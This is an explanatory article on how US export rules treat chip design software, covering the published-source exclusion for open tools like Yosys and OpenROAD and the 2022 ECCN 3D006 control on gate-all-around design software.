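# Export-control status of publicly available open-source chip design software

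## What is chip design software, and how do US export controls work?

Electronic design automation (EDA) is software for designing, simulating, laying out and checking computer chips. An advanced chip has billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, so engineers write a description of what a circuit should do, and EDA programs compute which components it needs, where they go and how the wires between them run. The result is a layout file for a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. Three companies dominate the EDA market, but there are also open-source tools, whose source code anyone may download, use, change and pass on.

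The United States controls exports of some EDA software under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), its main rules on exports of civilian and dual-use items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the EAR and calls the software ECAD, for electronic computer-aided design. Published software is outside the EAR, with a few exceptions, so open-source tools can have a different legal status from commercial products that do much the same job.

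### From RTL to GDSII

A circuit that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers is about the smallest useful example. Users of the open tools call it gcd, and VLSIDA's user guide *OpenROAD Flow Scripts (ORFS) and OpenROAD* includes commands for running it.

The designer first describes the chip at the register transfer level (RTL), specifying the registers, which store bits, and the logic that signals pass through between clock ticks. In gcd, two registers hold the two numbers. At each tick the logic subtracts the smaller from the larger, until they are equal: 18 and 12 become 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, and the answer is 6. The RTL description doesn't depend on how the chip will be manufactured, so an engineer can simulate it and check the arithmetic before choosing a factory.

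Every later step depends on the factory and requires information from a process design kit (PDK), a foundry's files describing its transistors, wires and layout rules. Each manufacturing process has its own kit. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines a PDK as "a software tool provided by a semiconductor manufacturer" to ensure that designs respect the rules of a specific process, although a PDK is mostly data.

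Next, a synthesis program translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The PDK lists the available gates, called standard cells, with the function, delay and power use of each. The subtraction in gcd becomes a group of these cells, and its registers become flip-flops, cells that each store one bit.

Next, floorplanning sets the outline of the block, and placement arranges the cells in rows inside it. In the flow VLSIDA describes, the program spreads the gates out roughly, puts the input and output pins around the perimeter, resizes gates and adds buffers to speed up slow signals, and then moves each gate to its final position. The PDK supplies the dimensions of every cell and the grid on which cells must sit. Clock tree synthesis, a separate step, builds a branching network of buffers so that the clock signal reaches all the registers at nearly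 the same moment. This step needs the PDK's figures for how long each buffer delays a signal.

Routing draws the wires, first as approximate paths and then as exact shapes on the chip's metal layers. The PDK sets the number of layers, the minimum wire width and the minimum gap between wires. Once the wires are drawn, the tools use the PDK's data to estimate their resistance and capacitance, then run a final timing analysis. The analysis adds up the delays along every path and checks whether each signal arrives before the next clock tick. In gcd, the slowest path will usually run through the subtraction. If it is too slow, the designer lowers the clock speed or goes back a few steps.

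Two physical checks remain, and both use rule files from the PDK. A design-rule check looks for shapes that the foundry cannot manufacture reliably. A layout-versus-schematic check compares the circuit in the drawing with the circuit in the netlist. Tutorial slides by OpenROAD (2022), the main open project for layout, place both checks just before the finished file, which is in GDSII format. That file holds the shapes on every layer, including the internal layout of each standard cell, copied from the PDK. The foundry uses this file to make photomasks, the stencils for printing the chip.

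VLSIDA's guide shows how to run the same gcd description with two kits, nangate45 and asap7, by changing one setting. The numbers refer to 45- and 7-nanometre processes, though both kits are academic stand-ins that no foundry uses to make chips. OpenROAD's tutorial shows how to take a small processor called Ibex through the flow with SKY130, an open kit for a real 130-nanometre process. Much of what makes a design "advanced" therefore depends on the kit, and a general-purpose tool may work for several generations of transistor.

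The gate-all-around transistor (GAAFET) is the generation that matters most for US controls. In its predecessor, the FinFET, current flows through a thin upright fin, and the gate that switches it covers three sides. In a GAAFET, the gate completely surrounds the channel, which gives it better control of the current and reduces leakage at very small sizes. BIS's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) describes the design as key to processes of 3 nanometres and below, and created a control, 3D006, on ECAD software specially designed for chips that use it.

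### The vendors and the open tools

The three dominant vendors are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA (formerly Mentor Graphics). Together they held more than 70% of China's EDA market in 2025, according to a figure from the state news agency Xinhua that Mo and Goh of Reuters cited. Each sells tools for most or all of the steps from RTL to GDSII.

Open tools tend to cover one part of the job each:

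| Tool | Function | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Yosys | Synthesis, from RTL to gates | ISC |
| OpenROAD | Floorplanning, placement, clock tree, routing, timing analysis | BSD 3-clause |
| Verilator | Fast simulation of RTL | LGPL version 3 or Artistic 2.0 |
| KLayout | Viewing, editing and checking layouts | GNU GPL |
| Magic | Layout editing, design-rule checks, extraction of circuits from layouts | Berkeley-style |
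| ngspice | Simulation of circuits at the level of individual transistors | Mostly BSD |

The ISC, BSD and Berkeley licences let a company build the code into a closed-source product. The GPL, and to a lesser degree the LGPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source. None of these licences limits who may receive the code or where.

Users can chain these programs together. OpenROAD's flow scripts call Yosys for synthesis and use KLayout to export the GDSII file. The OpenROAD documentation recommends KLayout or Magic for the final design-rule check.

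### Working through the EAR

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* sets out the order of analysis. An exporter first establishes whether an item is subject to the regulations. If it is, the exporter works out what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The exporter considers licence exceptions only if those answers produce a licence requirement.

An item is "subject to the EAR" if it is within BIS's jurisdiction. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this covers nearly everything inside the United States and US-origin items anywhere in the world. It also covers some foreign-made items, either because they contain more than a set share of controlled US content or because their makers used certain US technology, software or equipment. The exclusion that matters for open tools is the one for published software. If software is not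 subject to the EAR, the exporter has nothing further to check except a prohibition on US persons supporting weapons programmes, which applies whatever the software.

"Not subject to the EAR" and "no licence required" mean different things, and BIS warns against confusing them in the regulations. Plenty of software is subject to the EAR but needs no licence for most customers. Its exporter still has to check each customer and each use, and a licence requirement can arise overnight if BIS adds a country or a company to its restrictions. Software outside the EAR needs no such check, and BIS would have to bring it into scope before requiring a licence.

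Under the EAR, an export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, including an electronic one. A reexport moves an item that is subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, and showing someone the code or discussing it can be enough. BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a vendor in California needs a licence to give a Chinese engineer on a work visa access to the source code of a closed design tool if it would need one to send that code to China. Object code, the compiled form in which vendors normally ship their programs, does not trigger the deemed export rule.

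#### Classification, and why most EDA is 3D991

Items are classified under the Commerce Control List, which BIS maintains. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3D991, the 3 stands for electronics and the D for software; an E instead of the D would mean technology, roughly know-how and design information. Each entry also lists its reasons for control, such as national security (NS) or anti-terrorism (AT). Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are designated EAR99. BIS still has jurisdiction over these items, though the label is easy to misread as an exemption.

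Most commercial EDA software falls under 3D991, which covers software specially designed for developing, producing or using ordinary electronic devices. Software in this entry is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. Cadence says in a blog post that EDA software up to tapeout, the point at which a finished layout goes to the foundry, is under a "low-level control" in this entry. Ansys also classifies its chip-analysis programs RedHawk and Totem under 3D991.

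The most detailed public list is Siemens' *Export Control Classification of Software products*. It classifies Calibre (physical checks), Aprisa (placement and routing) and Questa (simulation) as 3D991. Several programs for designing circuit boards are only EAR99, although one of them, PADS, moves up to 3D991 when it comes with chip simulation. The gate-all-around versions of Calibre and Aprisa, Calibre GAA and Aprisa GAA, are listed separately under the stricter 3D006. These are Siemens' own classifications. Exporters normally classify their products themselves and are responsible for getting it right, though they can ask BIS for a ruling.

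Like gate-all-around design, some other functions take a tool out of 3D991. The eCFR lists ECAD software that integrates several dies into one package under 3D992, and ECAD software for multipatterning, a technique that prints one layer in several passes, under 3D993. BIS amended the EAR again on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly concerns advanced chips and the data centres that rent out their computing power. Neither the rule's summary nor a law firm's overview, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists any change to 3D991 or to the definitions of export and publication.

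#### Destination, buyer and use

Whether an export needs a licence also depends on its destination. For most countries, the exporter takes the reasons for control from the ECCN entry and looks them up in BIS's *Commerce Country Chart*, a grid of countries and reasons. An X in the cell means that the export needs a licence. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria have separate embargo rules, and BIS aims its anti-terrorism controls at the last three. An item controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons can therefore go to most countries, including China, without a licence. BIS suspended that freedom for a few weeks in 2025 by writing to vendors. That July, Tony Hemmelgarn, the head of Siemens's software business, announced that the company had restored Chinese customers' access to 3D991 software (*A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*, 2025).

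Whether an export needs a licence can also depend on who the buyer is. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Sending them items subject to the EAR requires a licence, in many cases even for EAR99 items. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* describes one example. BIS had put China's National University of Defense Technology on the list in February 2015, over supercomputers that it linked to nuclear weapons work. According to the order, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university under an alias, "Central South CAD Center", until September 2020. BIS counted 56 sales and loans worth about $45 million. The software involved was classified as 3D991 or EAR99, so an ordinary Chinese chip company could have bought it without a licence.

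The same order covers three other companies, Huawei, SMIC and Mikron, which downloaded Cadence software after BIS had listed them. BIS treated the downloads as illegal exports even though the companies never received the keys to unlock most of the software.

The rules on whether a listing also covers a company's subsidiaries are unsettled. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to foreign firms at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended that change. The suspension lasts until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

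BIS restricts some uses of the software, including work on supercomputers in China, even when the buyer is not on any list. The 3D991 entry also includes a note about additional licence requirements for certain fast microprocessors and the software for developing them.

If any of these answers produces a licence requirement, the exporter can check whether a licence exception applies. An exception is a standing permission for exports that meet set conditions. Under BIS's 2022 rule, 3D006 software may be eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization, an exception mainly for exports to US allies and partners. Exceptions mostly help with requirements based on the software's classification and destination. They are generally not available for restrictions on particular buyers and uses, which tend to be the reason when 3D991 software needs a licence.

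## Why is published source code outside the US export rules?

Published source code is outside the EAR because BIS excludes published information and software in Section 734.3(b)(3) of the regulations. Section 734.7 defines "published". Neither section mentions open-source software. Journal articles, conference papers and theses in university libraries are outside the EAR under the same definition.

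BIS gives its clearest reason in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations: Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), in guidance on patents, which have a separate exclusion. The agency reasons that export controls cannot restrict access to patented technology because anyone can take it from the public record and pass it on. The same reasoning applies to a public code repository. If an engineer in Shanghai can download Yosys from the project's website, requiring a licence before someone in Texas emails her a copy would not restrict her access to it.

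That reasoning covers only copies of what is already public, and doesn't explain why BIS also lets people publish controlled software without asking first. The reasons for that seem to be research policy and international practice. NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive, defined the kind of open research that the government would generally not restrict, and BIS keeps its own research exclusion in line with it. In its final rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), BIS also notes that its wording on publication is substantially the same as that of four international export control groups, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods.

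### Why the ECCN of published code doesn't matter

Section 734.3(a) makes a wide range of items subject to the EAR, except those excluded by paragraph (b), which include published software. An American program on an American server would otherwise be subject to the EAR because of both its location and its origin, but neither ground applies once the program is published. BIS calls this part of the regulations "the first step", and the Commerce Control List, with its ECCNs, comes later, in Part 774.

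Suppose a company sells a layout program to selected customers and classifies it as 3D991. It then posts the complete source code on a public website under a BSD licence. The program's function hasn't changed, so 3D991 still describes it. But the entry only controls items that are subject to the EAR, and the posted code no longer is. Code that matched a much stricter entry would also stop being subject to the EAR if it were published this way.

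Publishing technology is also outside the EAR, however strictly its subject matter is controlled. BIS gives the example of a scientist who wants to send a foreign journal a paper in a research area that needs a licence for every country except Canada. BIS says she needs no licence, because the EAR don't cover technology that is already published or that the transaction itself makes public.

ECCNs do matter for two exceptions, which cover certain encryption software and files for making firearms, because BIS uses control-list entries to define both. Neither exception is about chip design.

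### The definition, clause by clause

Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published when it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". That was the wording in August 2026, and BIS mentions no change to it in the summary of its November 2026 rule.

BIS explains that "unclassified" refers to official secrecy and describes information that the government has not classified under Executive Order 13526 or a similar order. BIS also calls the choice of an ECCN "classification", but that is a separate matter. A program can have a strict ECCN and still be unclassified, and practically all commercial EDA software is unclassified.

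"Made available to the public" requires actual availability. For example, BIS does not consider a doctoral thesis published if it exists somewhere in a university but isn't readily available in the university's library. By the same logic, a research group that would email its code to anyone who asked has probably not published it yet.

"Without restrictions upon its further dissemination" means that the public must be free to pass the material on after receiving it. A confidentiality agreement would violate this condition, but ordinary copyright does not, according to BIS. Most of the difficult questions about software licences concern terms that fall between these two.

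The section then gives five routes to publication:

- Subscriptions that any individual can obtain or buy without restriction.
- Libraries and other collections open to the public.
- Unlimited distribution at a conference, trade show or similar event that the interested public can generally attend.
- Public dissemination in any form, including posting on websites available to the public.
- Submission of a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or other "representation of knowledge", with the intention of making it public if the recipient accepts it for publication or presentation. The recipients can be co-authors, editors, reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research.

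The list of routes begins with "such as", so the routes are examples and other ways of reaching the public can count. Open tools almost always use the fourth route. The fifth is unusual because it applies before the public can see the material. A developer can send a paper describing a new routing algorithm to reviewers abroad, and the paper is outside the EAR even if they reject it.

### The older test and the 2016 revision

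The present wording took effect on 1 September 2016. Before that, whether information counted as published depended mainly on price and general availability. Under the 2001 text of BIS's rules, information was published when it became "generally accessible to the interested public". That public could be quite small, such as people in one engineering discipline, but the publisher had to give the material away or charge no more than the cost of reproducing and distributing it. The same price limit applied to software. Universities worked with this test for years, and COGR, an association of research universities, reproduced it in a handout, *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001).

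Exceeding the price limit was enough to make a publication subject to the EAR. In official questions and answers from the 2011 edition of the regulations, BIS (2011) considered a consulting firm that sold handbooks on designing and building integrated circuit plants. Each cost about $500 to publish and sold for about $15,000. BIS answered that the handbooks were subject to the EAR because of the price. The price could include overhead and a normal profit on distribution, but not any of the cost of developing the product. A software company that charged enough to pay its programmers would therefore have exceeded the limit.

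The 2016 definition replaces the price limit with a condition that further dissemination be unrestricted, and its first route covers information that people "purchase". BIS described the new definition as having the same scope in a simpler structure, which seems inconsistent with the example of the $15,000 handbooks. If the firm sold them to anyone who wanted them and let buyers pass copies on, they would seem to be published under the new wording, whatever the price.

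Some commenters thought the draft definition made publication too easy. One called internet posting a "loophole" because the site might be obscure and the definition sets no minimum time online. Another warned of "the risk of intentional abuse". A third observed that the draft wording suggested that releasing technology subject to the EAR would take it out of the EAR. BIS didn't dispute any of this. It confirmed that software published as Section 734.7 describes is not subject to the EAR, and it didn't set requirements for how prominent a website must be or how long a file must stay there.

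Another commenter pointed out that the definition doesn't address material posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed but replied that other laws cover such cases. The omission could matter to an open project if a contributor pasted in code from an employer's closed tool. The 2011 guidance on electronic bulletin boards had assumed that the uploader owned or had created the material. The current definition contains no such condition, and BIS has not said whether stolen code counts as published. The project would have good copyright reasons to remove it either way.

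### Applying the definition to Yosys and OpenROAD

Yosys clearly counts as published because it is unclassified, anyone can download its source code from a public website, and the ISC licence lets recipients copy and redistribute the code. OpenROAD, which has a BSD licence, counts as published for the same reasons.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, reaches this conclusion for open source generally in its guidance, *US Export Controls and Open Source Technology*, first issued in July 2020 and updated since. The part on the EAR, *The EAR and Open Source Software*, treats four kinds of publicly posted material as published: software, binaries, specifications and files that describe hardware designs. On this reading, the public RTL of an open processor and the files of an open PDK such as SKY130 are outside the EAR, as are the tools that process them.

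The foundation has an obvious interest in this answer, but its reading stays close to the regulation. Under that reading, source code is outside the export rules only if it is publicly available without restrictions on further dissemination. A project that calls itself open source but keeps its repository private would not qualify.

#### Attribution, copyleft and stricter licences

The ISC and BSD licences require anyone who passes on the code to keep the copyright notice, and the GPL also requires them to make the source code available. Someone reading Section 734.7 very literally could call these conditions restrictions on dissemination.

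That reading would wrongly exclude books in public libraries, which are published even though owning a copy gives no right to print and sell more. BIS states that copyright protections are not the kind of restriction the definition means. Open-source licences rest on copyright and give recipients more freedom than they would have without a licence. BIS has no specific guidance on attribution or copyleft, but it is hard to see how permitting more copying could make a program less published.

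It is harder to say whether software counts as published if its licence forbids redistribution. For example, anyone may be free to download a placement tool but have to agree not to pass it on. One argument is that copyright law already forbids redistribution without permission, so the licence only repeats a restriction that BIS disregards. The opposing argument is that an explicit promise not to redistribute is, on a plain reading, a restriction on further dissemination, and that BIS did not mention contractual promises in its answer about copyright.

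BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* offers some indirect support for the first view. It lists free apps and free downloads of mass-market software as common examples of publicly available items, and licences for such apps often forbid redistribution. But the page is about encryption and doesn't discuss licence terms, so a developer who relied on it to export a design tool that users can't redistribute would be taking a risk that an ordinary open-source licence avoids.

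"Academic use only" can mean two things. If anyone may download and share the tool but companies may not use it in products, the licence restricts use but not dissemination. The definition of "published" contains no condition about use, so the tool is probably published. If only people with university addresses can download the tool, it isn't available to the public in the ordinary sense. The pre-2016 text might have covered this case, since it accepted distribution to a specialist community. The present text refers only to "the public", although a university could cite BIS's claim that the scope stayed the same.

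#### Logins and prices

BIS has issued no guidance on website logins. The closest comparison is with libraries, which BIS considers open to the public even if they control entry for physical security. Material available by subscription also counts as published if any individual can subscribe. Source code should therefore still count as published if access requires a free account that anyone can create.

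Source code no longer counts as published if somebody approves each applicant, because it is then available only to the people chosen. A maintainer who blocks visitors from China as a precaution under the export rules also makes the code less available to the public, which weakens the argument that those rules don't apply.

Yosys and OpenROAD are free, so price doesn't affect their status. For a tool that costs money, the current definition seems less strict about price than BIS's guidance. The agency's encryption page refers to apps available free of charge, and in its 2016 answers BIS still requires fees for open conferences and factory tours to be reasonably related to costs. BIS hasn't explained how much a company can charge for published software.

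A company may also charge for supplying a program that is free elsewhere. In the 2011 guidance, BIS considered information in a public library to be publicly available even though an electronic service charged a substantial fee for it. By analogy, Yosys stays published when a firm sells a packaged copy with technical support, but any private additions the firm makes need their own analysis.

#### Binaries and closed products

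Section 734.7 applies to "software" and does not require the release of source code. The 2011 questions and answers stated that when a program's source code is publicly available, the machine-readable code compiled from it is too. They also treated machine-readable software released without source as publicly available if the price was low enough. BIS's example of free apps also suggests that source is not required, since many come without it. Those questions and answers are no longer in the regulations, but the 2016 definition does not contradict them on this point.

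If a vendor published a free layout viewer as a binary but kept the source secret, the binary would be outside the EAR. The source would still be subject to the EAR because nobody outside the company could obtain it, and showing the source to a foreign engineer in the United States could be a deemed export.

Permissive licences let a company build public code into a closed product. BIS warns in its encryption guidance that an item isn't publicly available merely because it incorporates or calls open-source code. It is a new item, and the exporter has to evaluate it as a whole. The same reasoning should apply to a commercial synthesis program built on Yosys. The Yosys code inside it remains published, but the product has its own export-control status and probably an ECCN of 3D991.

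### Fundamental research in universities

Source code in a university lab may go unpublished for years. During that time, showing it to a Chinese doctoral student in California would be a deemed export if the code were subject to the EAR. The lab would seldom need a licence for ordinary 3D991 software, but it might need one for software under a stricter entry.

Section 734.8 excludes from the export rules technology and software that arise during, or result from, fundamental research, as long as the researchers intend to publish them. BIS defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A lab writing a new placement program for public release can therefore share the unfinished code with foreign students and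 colleagues abroad.

BIS's 2015 proposal for this section used only the word "technology", and thirty-two commenters asked BIS to add software or source code. Some argued that researchers may express their findings in natural language or in computer language. BIS agreed and added "software" throughout. A routing algorithm now has the same status whether researchers describe it in a paper or write it in C++.

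The exclusion depends mainly on whether the researchers are free to publish. A company that sponsors the work may check a draft for its own confidential information or briefly delay publication to protect a patent. But if it can decide to keep the results as trade secrets, the exclusion no longer applies to them. According to BIS, a decision to restrict publication can create a licence requirement for future exports of the restricted material, but it doesn't turn past exchanges into violations.

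Government funding does not end the exclusion. BIS gives the example of a Defense Department contract under which the department has ninety days to review papers and must approve any foreign nationals on the project. Researchers who follow those terms need not worry about violating the EAR, but the exclusion doesn't cover exports of results they share in breach of the terms.

BIS presumes that research at accredited American universities is fundamental, though the facts of a project can rebut the presumption. Company research can also be fundamental if the researchers have the same freedom to publish.

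The exclusion covers the results of research but not everything used to produce them. A chip design lab, for example, may need a foundry's PDK to test its program on a modern process. If the foundry supplies the PDK under a confidentiality agreement, using it in a university lab doesn't make it fundamental research. BIS discusses a similar case, in which a company wants to share proprietary information with a university group that includes a Chinese researcher. The EAR don't apply to the transfer if the university may publish the information freely, but if the parties have agreed to keep it secret, the company must first find out whether it needs a licence. A student might therefore be free to work on all of the lab's placement program but still need a licence to see the PDK.

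Section 734.3(b)(3) separately excludes instruction in an academic institution's catalogue courses and associated teaching laboratories. BIS gives the example of a graduate course on designing and manufacturing very high-speed integrated circuits. The professor needs no licence to teach it, even if some students come from countries to which exports of such technology need one, and even if the lectures include unpublished results from the professor's own lab. A company's private training course would normally not qualify.

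### Who decides whether code is published?

Developers normally decide for themselves whether their project meets the definition, then post the code without having to register it or wait for approval. The Linux Foundation mentions one extra step for projects that include non-standard cryptography. It also advises that meetings about business matters, event planning and marketing are outside the EAR because they don't involve sharing controlled software or technology.

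A developer who is unsure whether code is subject to the EAR will find it hard to get an official answer. Under Section 734.6, BIS is the only agency responsible for determining this, and the 2001 version of that section let people ask BIS for a determination. The current version, which BIS last amended in 2013, offers classifications and advisory opinions to people who are unsure whether an item "subject to the EAR" needs a licence. That wording presupposes that the item is subject to the EAR, yet Section 734.2 still refers readers to Section 734.6 for help determining whether it is.

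Under section 734.3(d), which was not in the 2001 text, nobody may rely on a BIS classification or advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR. Suppose the OpenROAD developers asked BIS to classify a release and BIS answered 3D991. They would know which entry describes the program if the EAR apply to it, but not whether the EAR apply. The public release would still be outside the EAR if it met the definition of published.

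The paragraph doesn't mention letters that reach the opposite result. According to the 2011 guidance, BIS sometimes wrote such letters and could classify software as not subject to the EAR when the price was above the old limit but BIS still judged it low enough. It is unclear whether BIS would write such a letter for an open design tool today.

Most projects will have to rely on the definition and on published guidance, including BIS's examples, which the agency describes as "illustrative, not comprehensive". These should be enough for a tool with public source and a standard open-source licence. They give much less support to a project with a no-redistribution licence or a closed membership, which may find it easier to change its terms of release than to get a ruling. The Linux Foundation also cautions that its guidance covers only export controls, and that sanctions and other laws can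 still restrict who works together on a project.

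## What does the 2022 control on gate-all-around design software cover?

The 2022 control covers ECAD software specially designed for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors and also specially designed either to turn RTL into GDSII or to optimise power or timing. BIS added it to the Commerce Control List as ECCN 3D006. Most commercial design tools fall outside this entry, and those inside it need a licence only for some destinations. The rule made some sales of advanced EDA software to China depend on a licence but, contrary to a common claim, did not ban such sales.

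The control's scope depends mostly on the term "specially designed", which the EAR defines at length. When BIS issued the rule, it admitted that the term is hard to apply to design software.

### From Wassenaar to the Commerce Control List

The control originated in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which works by consensus. In December 2021 its 42 member states, which do not include China, agreed to add items to its list of dual-use goods. BIS's press release, *Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls* (2022), names four of them: GAAFET design software, two materials for chip substrates (gallium oxide and diamond) and a combustion technology for gas turbines. Wassenaar decisions don't bind companies directly, because each member has to write them into its own law.

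BIS implemented the controls on the four items on 15 August 2022, before the rest of the December decisions, because it had identified them as "Section 1758 technologies". Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to US national security. BIS no longer labels each technology as emerging or foundational because it found the two hard to distinguish.

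BIS argues that the software should be controlled because military and aerospace companies use ECAD to design complex chips, and gate-all-around transistors would make those chips faster, more efficient and more resistant to radiation. BIS mentions defence and communications satellites as applications.

The controls on the other three items took effect immediately. BIS delayed 3D006 until 14 October 2022 because its technical advisory committees wanted companies to have a chance to comment first. A week before that date, BIS announced a much broader set of controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China. The claim about a ban may come from confusing the two measures.

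### The wording of 3D006

A tool falls under 3D006 if it meets every element of the heading and at least one of the two paragraphs below it.

The heading starts with ECAD software, which the entry defines as tools for "designing, analyzing, optimizing, and validating" the performance of a chip or circuit board. Nearly every program mentioned so far would meet this definition, including the open ones. The software must also be for the "development" of integrated circuits, which under the EAR covers all stages before serial production, such as design, analysis and layout.

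The control covers only software for designing circuits with "any" GAAFET structure. BIS defines a GAAFET as a device with one or more conducting channels and a common gate that surrounds all of them and controls their current. The definition mentions nanowires (channels shaped like thin wires) and nanosheets (channels shaped like flat ribbons). A FinFET doesn't qualify, because its gate covers only three sides of the channel.

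Whether 3D006 applies depends on the structure of the transistor. The entry has no threshold in nanometres, although BIS associates gate-all-around transistors with processes of 3 nanometres and below. TSMC, the largest foundry, builds its 3-nanometre chips with FinFETs, so a tool made specially for that process is outside 3D006.

The software must then meet one of these two paragraphs:

- **3D006.a:** it is specially designed for implementing RTL to GDSII, or an equivalent standard.
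- **3D006.b:** it is specially designed for optimising power or timing rules.

It is unclear whether paragraph (a) requires the whole flow from RTL to GDSII or only one step. BIS describes a complete flow as including design planning, power optimisation, physical synthesis, clock tree synthesis and routing, but also notes that vendors often sell their software in modules. Siemens seems to think one step can be enough, since its public list puts Calibre GAA, which does physical checks on a finished layout, under 3D006. This is only one company's reading, though a vendor has little commercial reason to choose the stricter entry unnecessarily.

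Some specialised software probably meets the heading but neither paragraph. For example, a program that simulates how electrons move through a single nanosheet transistor is highly specific to GAAFETs, but it doesn't produce a layout from RTL or optimise the power or timing of a circuit.

BIS says the control applies to a tool that meets the description "whether it is exported with a PDK or separately", so a vendor can't avoid it by leaving out the foundry's process design kit (PDK). By the same logic, adding a gate-all-around PDK to the download shouldn't bring an ordinary tool under 3D006, because the control depends on how the tool itself was designed.

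### Which exports need a licence?

BIS controls 3D006 software for national security (column 2 of the Commerce Country Chart) and anti-terrorism (column 1). The national security column has an X, which marks a licence requirement, for China and most countries that are not close US allies, but not for Japan, Germany or the United Kingdom. A vendor in California can therefore send a 3D006 tool to an ordinary customer in Tokyo without a licence but needs one for a customer in Shanghai.

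The same columns apply to deemed exports of source code. Showing the source code of a closed 3D006 tool to a Chinese engineer in California requires a licence, but showing it to her Japanese colleague does not.

Strategic Trade Authorization, the exception for allies and partners, may remove the need for a licence in some of the countries that have an X. Another exception, Technology and Software under Restriction (TSR), is not available under this entry. TSR lets companies send certain software to a large group of countries if the recipient first promises in writing not to pass it on to restricted destinations. China isn't in that group, so allowing TSR would have made it easier to export only to other countries.

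The claim about a ban is therefore wrong on several points. 3D006 doesn't name China, and it requires a licence instead of prohibiting sales. BIS invited comments to help officials review licence applications. Tools for FinFET chips, including those at 5 and 7 nanometres, could stay under 3D991, and a Chinese company that wasn't on the Entity List could generally keep buying them. If BIS refused every application, the licence requirement would work much like a ban, but only for gate-all-around tools. BIS used a separate measure when it halted sales of 3D991 software to China for a few weeks in 2025.

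### The "specially designed" test

Section 772.1 of the EAR defines "specially designed" more technically than everyday English, in which a tool is specially designed for something if its makers had that purpose in mind. Paragraph (a) of the definition catches items, and paragraph (b) then releases some of them.

Under paragraph (a)(1), an item is covered if its development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance, characteristics or functions in the control entry. Being able to perform those functions is not enough. For example, a text editor can open an RTL file for a gate-all-around chip, but none of its properties are peculiar to that task.

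Paragraph (a)(2) also covers parts, accessories and software for use "in or with" an item on the control lists. This seems less relevant to EDA, because a design program produces a chip's layout and normally has no role in the finished product, and because no entry lists chips simply for having gate-all-around transistors.

Paragraph (b) has six releases. One is for simple hardware such as screws and washers, and these are the others:

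| Release | When the software is not specially designed |
|---|---|
| (b)(1) | An official ruling has already placed it under an entry without the words "specially designed", or under EAR99 |
| (b)(3) | It has the same function and performance as software already used with items in production that are unlisted or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, and its form and fit are the same or equivalent |
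| (b)(4) | Its developers knew that it would be used both with more strictly controlled items and with items that are unlisted or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons |
| (b)(5) | Its developers made it for general purposes, with no particular item in mind |
| (b)(6) | Its developers knew that it would be used only with unlisted items, or with a mix of unlisted items and items controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons |

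The last three depend on what the developers knew while they were working. They need documents from that time, such as design or marketing plans, and can't just declare afterwards that they meant the tool to be general.

The releases are hard to apply to design software. BIS wrote the definition during a reform that moved many military parts from the State Department's control list to its own, and "in or with" makes sense for a bolt in an aircraft. It is less clear what a placement program is used "in or with". The natural reading is the chip being designed, but 3D006 has no note that confirms this.

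#### A router that reads any PDK

Suppose a company built a routing program years ago for ordinary chips. The program reads the number of metal layers, the minimum wire width and other rules from the user's PDK. Customers have used it with planar transistors and FinFETs, and one now loads a PDK for a gate-all-around process. The router produces a valid layout without changes to its code.

The program is ECAD software, and this customer is using it to develop a GAAFET circuit. But it draws wires for that circuit as it would for any other, and all the process-specific information comes from the kit. The program has no property peculiarly responsible for developing gate-all-around chips, so paragraph (a)(1) shouldn't cover it, and it would stay under 3D991.

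If BIS disagreed, the company could argue for release (b)(3) because its router has the same function and performance as the version that customers already use for ordinary chips. Its old design documents might also show that the engineers had no particular kind of chip in mind, which would support release (b)(5).

If the next version added a module for layout problems found only in gate-all-around designs, the company would have to classify that version again, and the classification could change. The company might prefer to sell the module separately so that the ordinary router clearly stayed under 3D991.

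#### A timing optimiser for nanosheets

A second company writes a program to speed up circuits made with nanosheets. A designer strengthens a FinFET transistor by adding whole fins, but can make smaller adjustments to a nanosheet transistor by changing the width of its sheets. The program finds the slowest paths in a circuit and chooses a sheet width for each cell on those paths, weighing speed against power use.

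This program meets the heading of 3D006 because nanosheet transistors are GAAFETs by definition, and the company developed the sheet-width algorithm specifically to design circuits with them. It also meets paragraph (b) because it optimises timing and power.

None of the releases seems likely to apply. A FinFET optimiser doesn't have the same function as the program, because it doesn't choose sheet widths. The company's plans describe a nanosheet product, which rules out the releases for mixed and general purposes. The program falls under 3D006, and the company needs a licence to sell it in China. Publishing the program's complete source code under an open-source licence would take the code outside the EAR.

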